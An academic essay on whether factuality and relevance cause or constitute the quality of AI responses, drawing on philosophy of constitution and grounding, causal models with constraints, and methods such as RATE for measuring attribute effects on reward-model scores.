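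The revised notion works much less well when applied directly to a whole and its constituents. Baumgartner and Gebharter reconstruct the definition of causation that goes with it and show that, without a restriction on variable sets, a whole and its constituents cause each other. On this definition, factuality causes quality because correcting a response's facts improves it. But some edits that improve a response also make it more factual, which would be enough for quality to cause factuality. CROME's causal claim is therefore true on this version of the theory, and so is its converse. Adding Baumgartner and Gebharter's clause about time rules out both claims.

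### Testing for constitution directly

The argument so far is that the dependence of quality on factuality does not look causal. There is also a well-known positive test for constitution, called mutual manipulability. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed it in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) to describe how neuroscientists decide which parts of an organism belong to a mechanism. On this test, a part's activity is a constituent of what the whole is doing if experimenters can change the whole by intervening on the part, and change the part by intervening on the whole.

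Baumgartner and Gebharter use the example of *Mimosa*, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. As they fold, certain cells release potassium, lose pressure and collapse. Blocking the potassium channels interferes with the folding, which is the bottom-up half of the test. Touching the plant makes the leaves fold and the cells release potassium, which is the top-down half. The release therefore seems to be part of the folding.

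In the corresponding test for quality, manipulation works from the bottom up because correcting errors improves a response. The top-down test is to have a writer raise a response's quality from 0.48 to 0.72 by any means. With factuality (F) at 0.6, perfect relevance would only bring quality to 0.6, so the writer also has to make the response more factual, and changing the whole therefore changes the part.

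But Craver wanted these manipulations to be interventions in Woodward's sense, and Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the top-down ones cannot be. Suppose that touching the plant is an intervention on the folding with respect to the potassium. The touch causes the folding, and since the folding cannot change without some change in the cells, the touch also causes a change in the cells. The third condition requires the causal path from the touch to the cells to run through the folding, but it does not, because constitution is not causation. The touch is therefore not an intervention, and neither is anything else that could change the whole together with its parts, so Craver's test, taken strictly, implies that nothing constitutes anything.

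Philosophers call a manipulation fat-handed when it also changes something other than its target, by a route that does not pass through the target. A drug trial can be fat-handed by accident, and a better design fixes it, but no design can prevent the problem when the target is a whole. For example, a writer who raises a response's quality must at the same time raise its factuality, its relevance or both.

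Several philosophers turned this obstacle into a criterion. As Krickel reconstructs it in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Felipe Romero's proposal is that every intervention on the whole must also change some component, and every intervention on a component must also change the whole. The second requirement is too strong because, as Krickel objects, some changes in a component make no difference to the whole. For example, correcting errors in a wholly irrelevant answer raises F but leaves V at 0, so by Romero's criterion factuality would not help make up quality.

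Baumgartner and Gebharter require only that every intervention on the whole also change at least one component. Krickel objects that this does not identify individual components. Stopping a moving car with a giant hammer also smashes the windscreen, but an intact windscreen is not a component of the car's motion. Similarly, adding a missing explanation makes a response both better and longer, but that edit alone cannot show whether length is part of the improvement.

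A later proposal, the no-decoupling theory, deals with this problem by looking for the smallest set of variables that always changes with the whole. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, defend it against more recent rivals. A constituent is a member of a set that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood.** What the members of the set represent is located within the whole in space and time.
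- **Coupling.** Every cause of the whole in the model also causes a change in at least one member.
- **Minimality.** Removing any member would break the coupling.
- **No decoupling.** The coupling survives however many further causes of the whole anyone adds to the model.

Apart from parthood, these conditions fit the toy standard well. Anything that changes V changes F or M, so {F, M} is coupled to quality. Removing F breaks the coupling, because correcting an error changes quality without changing relevance, and removing M breaks it in the same way. The set {F, M, L}, which adds length, is not minimal, because the coupling still holds without L. Factuality and relevance therefore qualify, but length does not. This matches CROME's division of the attributes and requires no causal arrow from factuality to quality.

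Woodward objects to calling an edit a "common cause" of factuality and quality because he thinks two effects of a common cause must be independently fixable, and factuality and quality are not. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the label does not matter and offer "two-path cause" instead, since they need only that the effects be different variables. Woodward's description seems more natural for quality, because an editor who corrects a date has made one change, which counts as an improvement under the standard.

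### From mechanisms to standards

The comparison with mechanisms fails on the parthood condition. A hippocampus is inside a mouse, but it is hard to say where the quality of an answer is. If it is where the text is, then factuality seems to lie partly outside the text, since whether the Oslo answer is true depends on events in Japan. If instead every property of a response is located where the response is, then factuality satisfies parthood, but so do length, font and file format, and the condition rules nothing out.

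Krickel's own account also depends on location in time. She divides the whole process into stages and asks whether some stage causes the part's activity and whether that activity causes some other stage. When a mouse swims through a water maze, where the experimenter places it affects what its hippocampus does, which affects when it finds the hidden platform. These are all causal relations between distinct events, so Woodward's conditions pose no problem. The hippocampus belongs to the mechanism because it is inside the mouse and its activity is causally connected to stages of the swim in both directions. But the quality of a finished answer has no stages. Reading the answer does, and a false statement in the second paragraph may well affect what a reader does next. That would make factuality a constituent of the reading, which is different from the quality of the answer.

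Kistler, writing in December 2025, accepts that experiments never detect constitution directly. He discusses a worm that backs away when something touches its head. In some experiments, researchers touch the worm, record a sensory neuron a moment later and then watch the worm retreat. In others, they stimulate or silence the neuron and watch for a difference in the retreat. All these results are about causes and effects separated by short delays. Kistler proposes that researchers first build a separate causal model for each candidate part, and then combine the models into one that also contains constitution. Information about space and time largely justifies the second step, in this case that the neuron is inside the worm and fires between the touch and the retreat.

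The first step applies easily to responses. Researchers can edit one attribute at a time and record how raters, reward models or readers react, and every such result is causal. The second step needs a different justification, because factuality is neither a spatial part of quality nor a stage in it. The evaluative standard takes the place of location. Factuality helps make up quality under V = F × M because that standard includes it.

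This also changes what experiments are for. Biologists had to discover that potassium release is part of the folding of *Mimosa*, and they could have been wrong. If raters write their standard down in advance, the coupling of quality to factuality and relevance follows by arithmetic, and there is nothing similar to discover. But most raters have never written their standard down, so it is useful to look for edits that decouple quality from these attributes. Suppose researchers believe that a group of raters cares only about factuality and relevance. They then find an edit, such as removing an insult, that changes neither attribute but that the raters still consider an improvement on reflection. Either the researchers' list is incomplete or the raters are mistaken. Researchers need a view about what makes an answer good to decide which, and further edits will not give them one.

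## How to model parts and wholes alongside causes

If factuality and relevance make up quality, a diagram of how a response gets its label must show both causal and constitutive links. Editing changes the text, and reading the text affects what a rater does, so those links are causal. The link from factuality and relevance to quality is constitutive. Medical researchers face the same mixture with total cholesterol, now the standard example in work on this problem.

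### Two diets with the same total

The simplest version of the example has two kinds of cholesterol: LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Total cholesterol is their sum. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) describe experiments that put patients on diets to raise or lower the total. Some found that a higher total reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. All the experiments may have been sound, because a diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can have the same effect on the total but opposite effects on the heart.

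Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a manipulation of a variable ambiguous when the chosen value doesn't settle the values of the underlying variables that cause the effect. In their invented example, LDL and HDL are each low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when one is low and the other high. The risk of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. A doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium could produce either combination. The overall risk in the example's population works out to about 0.48, so the treatment could cut the risk to a fifth of that or raise it by two thirds.

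Spirtes and Scheines accept several answers to the question of what setting the total to medium would do: both results, an average of them weighted by some prior probabilities, or "can't tell". They object to giving a single figure with no warning, which is what a randomised trial of one drug would produce. The trial wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on the total might have the opposite effect on the heart.

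"Raise this response's quality from 0.48 to 0.60" is ambiguous in the same way. If the response has F = 0.6 and M = 0.8, then under V = F × M an editor could raise its quality to 0.60 either by correcting errors until F is 0.75 or by cutting digressions until M is 1. If F is the share of the response's claims that are true, a reader who believes every claim would be misled by a quarter of them after the first edit and by two fifths after the second.

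According to *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025), an aggregate can appear harmful even when every part of it helps. Suppose readers take a quiz on what they have read, and their average score is 100 × F + 10 × M, so more factuality (F) and more relevance (M) both raise it. An answer with F = 0.6 and M = 0.8 has a quality of F × M = 0.48 and leads to a score of 68. An answer with F = 0.5 and M = 1 has a quality of 0.50 but leads to a score of 60. The second answer leads to a lower score despite its higher quality because it is less factual, and factuality affects the score more than relevance does.

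The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In a second example from Spirtes and Scheines, the risk of heart disease is 0.3 whichever kind of cholesterol is high, so setting total cholesterol to medium has one definite effect on the heart, though it may have no definite effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) shows that in linear systems, if people may change the parts in any way, changing their average has a single effect only when all the parts have equal effects. If people may only shift all the parts by the same amount, changing the average always has a single effect, a weighted average of the effects of the parts.

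The same idea applies when quality is a product, V = F × M. Changing quality has a definite effect on any outcome that depends on F and M only through their product. For other outcomes, we have to specify how the editor changes F and M. If an editor always improves both attributes by the same percentage, raising quality from 0.48 to 0.60 puts F at about 0.67 and M at about 0.89. That rule determines both values, but real editors are less consistent. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) makes a similar point about everyday causal claims, where the effect of changing an aggregate often depends heavily on how someone changes it.

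### Constraints and disconnected equations

A structural causal model is a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on the others and what happens when someone sets some of them from outside. The standard version lets the modeller set any combination of variables at once. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, point out that this would allow LDL to be set to 120 mg/dL, HDL to 70 and total cholesterol to 180, although 120 and 70 add up to 190. Independent fixability fails here again. The total could go in a separate model, but doctors need the quantities together because LDL is hard to measure directly, and they estimate it from the total and other measurements.

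Beckers and colleagues add a constraint, which is a set of allowed combinations of values. A solution of the model must satisfy the causal equations and belong to this set. Total cholesterol then needs no causal equation of its own, because the constraint determines its value from the values of its parts.

They also need a new operation, disconnecting a variable, which means deleting its causal equation so that only the constraints restrict it. They explain it with a model that contains the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, with the usual conversion as a constraint, and in which vulnerable people get heatstroke at 40°C. The weather has set the Celsius variable to 35. If the modeller sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104, which is 40°C, the model has no solution, because the causal equation for Celsius still gives 35. If the modeller first disconnects the Celsius variable, the constraint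 gives 40°C and the model predicts heatstroke.

In the cholesterol example, the modeller chooses which parts of the total to disconnect. If only LDL is disconnected, raising the total raises LDL by the same amount. If every part is disconnected, any split that adds up to the new total is a solution, which is how the formalism represents an ambiguous manipulation. The modeller can remove the ambiguity by stating which parts can change.

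If a model has no solution when Fahrenheit is set to 104, then "in every solution the patient gets heatstroke" is true, but so is "in every solution the patient stays well", because there are no solutions to contradict either. Anyone using a model that may lack solutions should therefore check that one exists before drawing a conclusion.

### Quality as a constraint

The running example fits this form. Let T be the text of a response, Q the query, W the state of the world and Y the rater's label, with the rival response taken as given. There are two causal equations:

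T = write(Q, U)

Y = rate(T, Q, N)

Here U stands for the writer's abilities and choices, and N for the rater's knowledge, mood and anything else that affects the verdict. The other relations are constraints:

F = truth(T, W)

M = relevance(T, Q)

L = length(T)

V = F × M

Factuality and length are on the list of constraints because a text does not cause its own truth or length. The only causal arrow from the text goes to the label.

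If the modeller replaces the text with a corrected version, the constraints give the new F, M, L and V, and the second causal equation gives the new label. If the modeller instead sets V to 0.60 directly, the model has no solution, because the first equation still produces the old text, whose quality is 0.48. If the modeller disconnects T and then sets V to 0.60, every text with that quality is a solution. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) describes the same asymmetry in the brain, where the exact timing of every neuron's firing determines whether a 30 Hz rhythm is present, but producing the rhythm need not determine when each neuron fires.

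If M is also set to 0.8, every solution has F = 0.75. But some solutions are long and others short, and raters may treat them differently, so "raise factuality and keep relevance fixed" is also an ambiguous manipulation with respect to labels. When CROME's oracle makes an answer more accurate, it produces one of many texts that would fit this instruction, and any measured effect on a rater or a reward model is the effect of that oracle's way of making the change.

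Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, had already proposed a different kind of constraint, mainly for systems that settle into an equilibrium, such as chemical reactions. They attach to each constraint a list of the interventions under which it holds. For example, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. An ordinary causal equation, such as the one for Y, holds unless someone sets the variable it determines, as a clerk does by typing a label into the database. A "functional law", such as V = F × M, holds under every intervention.

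This neatly states the difference between a label and quality, but it does not define constitution. Blom and colleagues also count the ideal gas law as a functional law, and physicists had to discover it. Their framework also has no operation for disconnecting a variable. Beckers and colleagues consider that operation important because it lets a modeller say how someone carries out an intervention.

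### A separate arrowhead for constitution

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have debated whether constitution belongs in causal diagrams. A common example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this with a direct arrow from sex to admission and an indirect path through choice of department.

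Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the arrow from sex to department. Such diagrams assume modularity, meaning that one can change any mechanism without changing the others. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the pattern of who applies to study mathematics is part of what sex is as a social status. Removing the pattern would change the category itself, so there is no reason to expect its other effects to stay the same.

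Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's clearest example is religion. They argue that the category "Catholic" would not be the same category without practices such as attending Sunday Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible, though they accept that an individual Catholic may reject the Pope and never go to Mass. But if a causal diagram has arrows from "Catholic" to these practices, modularity implies that one could have all Catholics attend synagogue on Saturdays without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or any of its other effects.

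The objection applies more directly to quality. No single response can keep its F and M but have a different V, so nothing corresponds to the lapsed Catholic. This does not depend on a disputed theory of society. Changing the standard, for example by no longer counting relevance, would correspond to changing what Catholicism is.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to draw constitutive diagrams, which would show what makes up a category. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, supply a notation, with circular arrowheads for constitutive links and ordinary ones for causal links. They use it mostly to mark what to avoid. If two features define each other through a social category, arrows between them form a loop in which neither comes first. They advise treating the category as a way of dividing people into groups and including at most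 one of its constitutive features in a causal model.

Following this advice for quality would mean removing V and either F or M. But removing V is enough, because factuality and relevance do not define each other. The notation is still useful for reading CROME's diagram. The arrow from the causal attributes to R* should have a circular head if R* is quality by a standard such as F × M, and an ordinary head if R* is the raters' verdict.

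*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) keeps race in the model as a high-level variable that causes worse treatment, and states explicitly which lower-level features constitute it. Critics can then challenge that statement separately from the causal claims. The equation V = F × M could likewise state what constitutes quality. Someone who thinks courtesy is part of a good answer would disagree with the equation, but may still accept everything the model implies about how raters behave.

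### One set of equations for both relations

A constraint only lists which values go together, so it has no direction. *Metaphysical Causation* (Wilson 2018) discusses an example from the philosopher Naomi Thompson in which having no direction seems right. The mass of a uniform object is its density times its volume, any two of the three fix the third, and it would be arbitrary to call two of them basic. V = F × M has the same form, but a response seems to be good because it is true and relevant, rather than true because it is good and relevant.

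Some philosophers would restore the direction by writing the relation as a structural equation. They call non-causal determination grounding, which covers any case where one fact holds in virtue of others. Jonathan Schaffer models grounding with the same equations as causation, except that the input variables stand for more basic facts instead of earlier events. Wilson goes further and holds that grounding is a type of causation. One advantage is that a single theory then covers both relations, and every explanation of this sort is causal.

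Wilson distinguishes "metaphysical" causation from the ordinary kind by asking why an equation belongs in the model. If the answer cites a law of nature, as it would for a stone breaking a window, the causation is ordinary; otherwise it is metaphysical. *Classifying Dependencies* likewise distinguishes causing from grounding by the status of the principles behind a dependence. The principle behind V = F × M is an evaluative standard, not a law of nature.

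On Wilson's theory, then, "factuality causes quality" is true in the sense that the existence of Socrates causes the existence of the set whose only member is Socrates. Machine-learning researchers probably mean something else by causal drivers. For readers who dislike this usage, Wilson suggests calling the general relation "objective explanation", with causation and grounding as its two types. In those terms, factuality helps to explain quality without causing it, although Wilson still thinks there is one basic relation where others see two.

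A drawback of Wilson's theory is its assumption that statements about what would follow from an impossible situation can be non-trivially true or false. A model with V as an ordinary variable needs a similar assumption, because it yields a result for a response with F = 0.9, M = 0.8 and the impossible quality of 0.2. In the framework of Beckers and colleagues, that case has no solution. This seems better for reward modelling, because nobody could collect data on such a response.

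Koslicki argues in *Where Grounding and Causation Part Ways* that structural equations fit grounding badly. Schaffer models a shirt that is red because it is maroon, using one variable that can be "maroon" or "navy" and another that can be "red" or "blue". Koslicki replies that a shirt that stops being maroon could become crimson and stay red, which contradicts Schaffer's slogan "wiggle the ground, and the grounded wiggles". Quality is also a counterexample to the slogan, since a response can go from F = 0.9 and M = 0.4 to F = 0.6 and M = 0.6 and still have V = 0.36. But the equation V = F × M gives the right value in both cases, so for quality the objection counts against the slogan and against variables with too few values, and much less against the equation.

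Bernstein, in *Grounding is not Causation*, accepts that formal models can represent both causation and grounding but argues that the likeness is superficial. An assassin can hasten a death from disease and a doctor can delay it, but nothing can hasten or delay grounding. Causation can also be probabilistic, whereas grounding cannot. Finally, an effect is something additional to its cause, but once God had created the grounds, he would not have to do anything more to create what they ground.

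Quality differs from labels in each of these ways. A slow connection can delay a rater's label, but a correction improves the answer immediately. Two raters may label the same response differently, even though its quality by a given standard has only one value. A true and relevant text is already good before someone rates it and gives it a label. An equation for labels should therefore allow for noise and perhaps delay, while an equation for quality should include neither.

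Extending causal models to cover grounding may also damage the theory of causation. Andersen argues in *Running Causation Aground* that it distorts the features that made those models attractive. Programs that infer causal diagrams from data are a likely example. They usually assume that two variables are independent, given some others, only when the structure of the diagram implies it. But once F and M are known, V cannot vary, so it is automatically independent of the label given F and M, even if raters respond only to quality. A program could easily conclude that quality makes no difference to raters.

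### Which calculations change

For a response with F = 0.6 and M = 0.8, the table compares a standard structural causal model, in which V is an effect of F and M, with a model in which V = F × M is a constraint.

| Question | V as an effect | V = F × M as a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Raise F to 0.75 and keep M. What is V? | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Replace the text with a given new text. What is the label? | Whatever the rating equation gives | The same |
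| Set V to 0.60. What happens to F and M? | Nothing | At least one of them changes |
| Set V to 0.60. How many false claims does the reader believe? | As many as before | It depends on the edit |
| Raise F, keeping M and V fixed. How does the label change? | By some definite amount | No such response exists |
| Given F and M, can V still vary? | Yes, if its equation includes noise | No |

Calculations that work forwards from a change to the text give the same results whether attributes cause quality or constitute it, so CROME's results fit either reading. The two readings can give different results when someone sets quality or holds it fixed separately from its attributes.

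The fifth row is the easiest to get wrong, because the mistake doesn't show up in ordinary statistics. Suppose a researcher scores many responses for F, M and V, and finds that the strength of raters' approval is well described by 0.3 × F + 0.5 × V. At M = 0.8, raising F by 0.1 raises V by 0.08, so approval rises by 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. That total is the same on both readings. But a researcher who takes V to be an effect of F will also say that 0.03 is the direct effect of factuality and 0.04 is the part that passes through quality. Checking the direct effect would require making a response more factual without changing its relevance or quality, which is impossible unless its relevance is 0. An editor could keep quality at 0.48 by raising F to 0.8 and lowering M to 0.6, but any change in approval would be the joint effect of making the answer more factual and less relevant.

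## Four things "quality" can name, and which of them attributes cause

In the regression example, raters' approval and the response's quality were separate variables. Researchers often use "quality" for both, and for two other things.

"Quality" can name four things in the case of the answer about Rayleigh scattering. The answer's merit, which V has stood for so far, is how good it is by a given standard. Under V = F × M, its merit is 0.81. A rater's judgement is what the rater thinks of the answer after reading it, which they may record as a label. A reward model's score is a number, such as the 2.0 in the earlier example. The benefit is what a user gets from the answer, such as an understanding of why the sky is blue.

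An answer can do well on one of these and badly on another. A hurried rater may prefer the vague answer, a badly trained reward model may give the scattering answer −3, and a user may close the window too early to learn anything from it, but its merit is still 0.81. CROME's diagram has a single node for merit and judgement, so whether its arrow from factuality is causal depends on which of the two the reader takes the node to mean.

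### Judgements, scores and benefits

A rater judges an answer after it is written, and the judgement has other causes, such as tiredness. Any judgement can occur with any values of F and M, so independent fixability holds. If correcting a date leads a rater to prefer an answer, the correction caused the preference.

Factuality affects raters' judgements only through what they know or check. When a new prime minister takes office, the Oslo answer becomes false even though its text hasn't changed. A rater who has heard the news will mark it down, but one who hasn't, and doesn't look it up, will judge the answer by how plausible it sounds.

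Once trained, a reward model that cannot search for information is like the rater who hasn't heard the news, because its score depends only on the query and the text. Replacing a false statement with a true one may well raise the score, because the model has learned something about which statements tend to be true. But if an election changes whether an existing answer is true, the score stays the same. So factuality causes the score when editing the text changes whether the answer is true, but not when an outside event does.

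The claim that attributes cause the score is about the number a computer outputs, which a developer could alter by changing the model's weights and a power cut could prevent. A fixed model gives the same text the same number every time, so the score is also mathematically a function of the text, just as V is, and the value of a function is not an effect of its inputs. But the computer's output has causes, as does the number a teacher writes after working out F × M on paper. The teacher's number may be wrong, whereas V is the correct value of F × M.

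Attributes can also cause benefits to the user, though these come later and depend on much else. A user can burn the rice despite having a correct recipe, or cook it well by luck with a wrong one. Learning something true is a common benefit, and the text causes only part of it. If a reader believes every claim in an answer with F = 0.6, the text causes all of those beliefs, but it doesn't make any of them true. For example, whether the sky scatters blue light more than red doesn't depend on the text.

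### How RATE measures an effect on a score

The clearest causal measurements in this area concern the reward model's score. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, estimate how much a score changes when a response gains or loses an attribute. They define this as an average treatment effect:

ATE = average of [R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

Here X is the query and R is the reward model's score. Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of a response, identical except that Y(1) has the attribute and Y(0) lacks it.

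Datasets rarely contain pairs of responses that differ in only one attribute. A naive estimate is the difference in average score between responses that have the attribute and those that lack it, but if the helpful responses in a dataset are also long, this mixes the effects of helpfulness and length. Asking a language model to change only the attribute in each response, then comparing the rewrite with the original, seems better, but the model also changes other things. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, nearly always corrects typos, even when not asked to.

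Their solution is to rewrite twice. The second rewrite restores the attribute's original value, and they compare the two rewrites, both of which GPT-4o has tidied up. In one example, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel. The original review starts with "It", is full of typos, and gets a score of −7.6 from the reward model. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and fixed the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. It then rewrote the new version to start with "It" again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0.

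That review comes from an experiment in which Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. The true effect of starting with a vowel on a reward model's score should be close to zero. As they increased the share of misspelt words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of this effect moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed near it.

Reber and colleagues' proof that the errors cancel makes two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that GPT-4o is as likely to fix typos when it adds an opening vowel as when it removes one. The second, additivity, is that these changes shift the score by an amount that does not depend on the response's other attributes. The accidental changes then contribute the same expected amount to both rewrites' scores, and subtracting one score from the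 other removes it. They present these assumptions as conditions under which the method works and do not claim that real reward models always meet them.

Additivity fails if attributes multiply. Suppose a reward model's score is F × C, where C is clarity, and the rewriter always raises clarity from 0.5 to 0.9. Raising F from 0.4 to 0.8 in the original text would add 0.20 to the score, but RATE would estimate 0.36, which is correct only for unusually clear texts.

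Reber and colleagues also tested RATE using a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, as the reward model. A review's length should hardly affect the classifier's output. They selected samples of reviews in which the correlation between length and positive sentiment ranged from zero to perfect. The naive estimate changed with the correlation and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, but RATE's estimate stayed close to zero throughout.

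On several leading reward models, the naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's, and those for sentiment were smaller. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. In one of their samples, a rough list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, and GPT-4o's shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.163. An estimate based on the first rewrite alone would attribute 0.040 to length. RATE's estimate is only 0.010, because most of the improvement remained after the shortening.

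NCSOFT built a reward model to correct several biases in an earlier model, including one towards length. By RATE's estimate, the designers reduced the length bias less than the naive comparison suggested, and they may have accidentally taught the model to penalise complexity.

### Changing helpfulness and nothing else

Reber and colleagues apply the same definition to helpfulness, and say that the two versions of a response should then have the same style, sentiment, topic and so on. Helpfulness is the hardest case for the method. A review's first letter can change while almost everything else about it stays the same, but two answers to a query that match in accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and every other way must be equally helpful. "All else" therefore has to exclude whatever makes an answer helpful.

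The definition then does not settle which of those ingredients should change. Suppose helpfulness is factuality times relevance (F × M), and a reward model's score depends only on relevance and equals 10 × M. An answer with F = 0.5 and M = 0.5 has a helpfulness of 0.25 and a score of 5. Raising either F or M to 0.8 increases helpfulness to 0.40, but raising F leaves the score at 5, while raising M increases it to 8. If a rewriter improves relevance in four cases out of five and factuality in the rest, the average effect of "helpfulness" on the score is 2.4. Raising helpfulness is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, like raising total cholesterol, because the effect depends on which ingredient changes.

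Rewriting twice doesn't remove the ambiguity. A rewriter that makes answers more helpful by adding relevant detail will probably make them less helpful by removing it, so length is likely to rise in one direction and fall in the other. This breaks the assumption that accidental changes don't depend on direction, and some of the effect of length would remain in the estimate.

Reber and colleagues write that "ambiguity in interventions is unavoidable in causal inference", and they recommend using the instruction to the rewriter to specify what the attribute means. For example, a rewriter may change one attribute when told to "Rewrite this response to be more helpful" and a different one when also told to provide more relevant information or clarification. Specifying the instruction gives the estimate a definite meaning, which is the average effect of a particular rewriter following that instruction.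 The estimate does not show how much helpfulness in general affects the reward model's score, because another rewriter with the same instruction could make a different mix of changes.

Changing even a simpler attribute, such as sentiment, can also change factuality. In another of their samples, an answer describes potatoes, okra and other vegetables as popular choices. GPT-4o made it negative by calling them unpopular, then positive again by calling them "unique and exciting options". The score fell from 0.109 to 0.090, then rose to 0.107. RATE attributes the 0.018 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, but some of it may come from the claim that the vegetables are unpopular, which contradicts the original answer. Some texts have no sentiment to change. GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to ask whether they should be "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues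 check for such cases by hand and use only datasets in which the attribute makes sense.

### How a property of the words affects a reader

A rewriter changes words, and a reader or a reward model responds to words, so attributes may seem to have no causal role. Social scientists face the same puzzle when they study how texts influence people. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) give the example of voters who each read a political candidate's biography and then rate the candidate. The researchers want to know whether mentioning military service affects the rating. They write this attribute as Z = g(T), where T is the text and g is a "codebook function", a rule that assigns each text a value, in this case 1 if the biography describes military service and 0 if it does not.

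Researchers can randomly assign whole biographies, but not military service by itself, because a biography can mention it in many ways. Egami and colleagues therefore need an assumption they call sufficiency, which is that people respond in the same way, on average, to any two texts with the same value of g. Sufficiency would fail if one biography added that the candidate was dishonourably discharged, since g is 1 with or without that detail. When sufficiency holds, military service has a definite average effect on ratings whichever wording the researchers use, even though the words determine whether it is present.

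The causal step is from the text to the reader. In the diagram that Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) give in *The Confounder Trap*, the reader perceives the attribute of interest and the text's other attributes, and these perceptions affect what the reader does next. The attributes are all deterministic functions of the words. The diagram doesn't require the words to cause the attributes in the way that they cause the reader's reaction.

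Neubrander and colleagues are mainly concerned with a statistical problem called a failure of overlap. Suppose analysts want to know whether positive reviews increase sales. Books and films may sell differently and also attract different reviews, so the analysts adjust for the rest of the text using a numerical summary made by a language model. But a detailed summary also encodes whether the review is positive, so no positive review can be compared with a negative one that has a similar summary.

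The paper bounds how bad this can get. Let e be the error rate of the best possible classifier that guesses the attribute from the summary. The share of texts whose probability of having the attribute lies between α and 1 − α is at most e / α. If that classifier is wrong about 1 per cent of texts, at most 10 per cent have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Neubrander and colleagues reduce the problem by hiding words such as "loved" and "hated" before making the summary.

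Hiding words would not help an analyst measure the effect of merit on readers while adjusting for factuality and relevance, because those two attributes determine merit exactly. A classifier given both would predict merit without error, so there would be no overlap. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) points out that the overlap assumption rules out any attribute that is a deterministic function of the rest of the text. An analyst can still estimate the effect of factuality on readers while adjusting for relevance, or the effect of relevance while adjusting for factuality.

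Lin and colleagues also distinguish two effects that an attribute can have. For example, inaccurate texts may also tend to be inflammatory. The natural effect of inaccuracy on readers includes the effect of that inflammatory language, while the isolated effect is the difference inaccuracy makes when the mix of other language is the same. A developer deciding whether to pay for fact-checking needs the isolated effect. The data for estimating it may already exist, because in many datasets researchers assigned annotators to texts at random, which makes the labelling an experiment.

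Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, describe how to produce texts for such experiments by adjusting features inside a language model while it writes, so that its comments vary in civility, for example. They acknowledge that this is rarely "surgical" and correct statistically for other changes in the text. One experiment they suggest would use people's ratings of the comments to find out which features affect "perceived civility". They are right to add "perceived", because removing an insult can cause a respondent to see a comment as civil but does not seem to cause the comment to be civil, since being free of insults is part of what civility is.

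### Whether merit has causes after all

On the argument so far, attributes constitute merit and do not cause it. Two ways of defining merit might seem to make attributes causes of it after all.

Developers increasingly define a reward by a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the basic formula as

reward = Σ wₖ × s(cₖ, x, y),

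where s(cₖ, x, y) is a mark for how well response y to query x meets criterion cₖ, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. In the rubric for the global warming table, accuracy had a weight of 0.3. Raising the accuracy mark from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore adds 0.12 to the total, and no experiment could show that it really adds 0.10. The marks make up the total because whoever wrote the rubric stipulated that they do.

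The marks usually come from a language model acting as a judge, and correcting an error may or may not lead that judge to give a higher mark for accuracy. A rubric-based reward therefore involves a causal step from the text to the marks and an arithmetic step from the marks to the total. In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) puts "caused" in quotation marks when he says that the answers to a test's items cause its total score, and he calls the relation "rather uninteresting".

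Defining a total doesn't make it a good measure of merit. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, warns that a scoring rule can define a score without establishing what the score means. A developer could give emoji a weight of 0.9 and call the total "quality", but nobody else would have any reason to accept the name. Shan and Shao describe systems that revise their rubrics during training. If the total rises after a revision, the responses may have improved, or the new rubric may score the same responses higher.

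Another view is that merit is a disposition to win approval from careful, well-informed judges, so an answer is good if such people would approve of it on reading it. This has some appeal because it connects merit with what people care about, while an answer that nobody reads can still be good. It also seems to make merit causal, because approval is an effect of reading the answer.

But the disposition to be approved of is different from the approval. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Dropping it causes it to break, while its molecular structure, given the laws of nature, makes it fragile without any further event. Similarly, an editor who corrects a date in an answer may cause a suitable judge to approve of it next week, but the answer has the disposition as soon as the correction is made.

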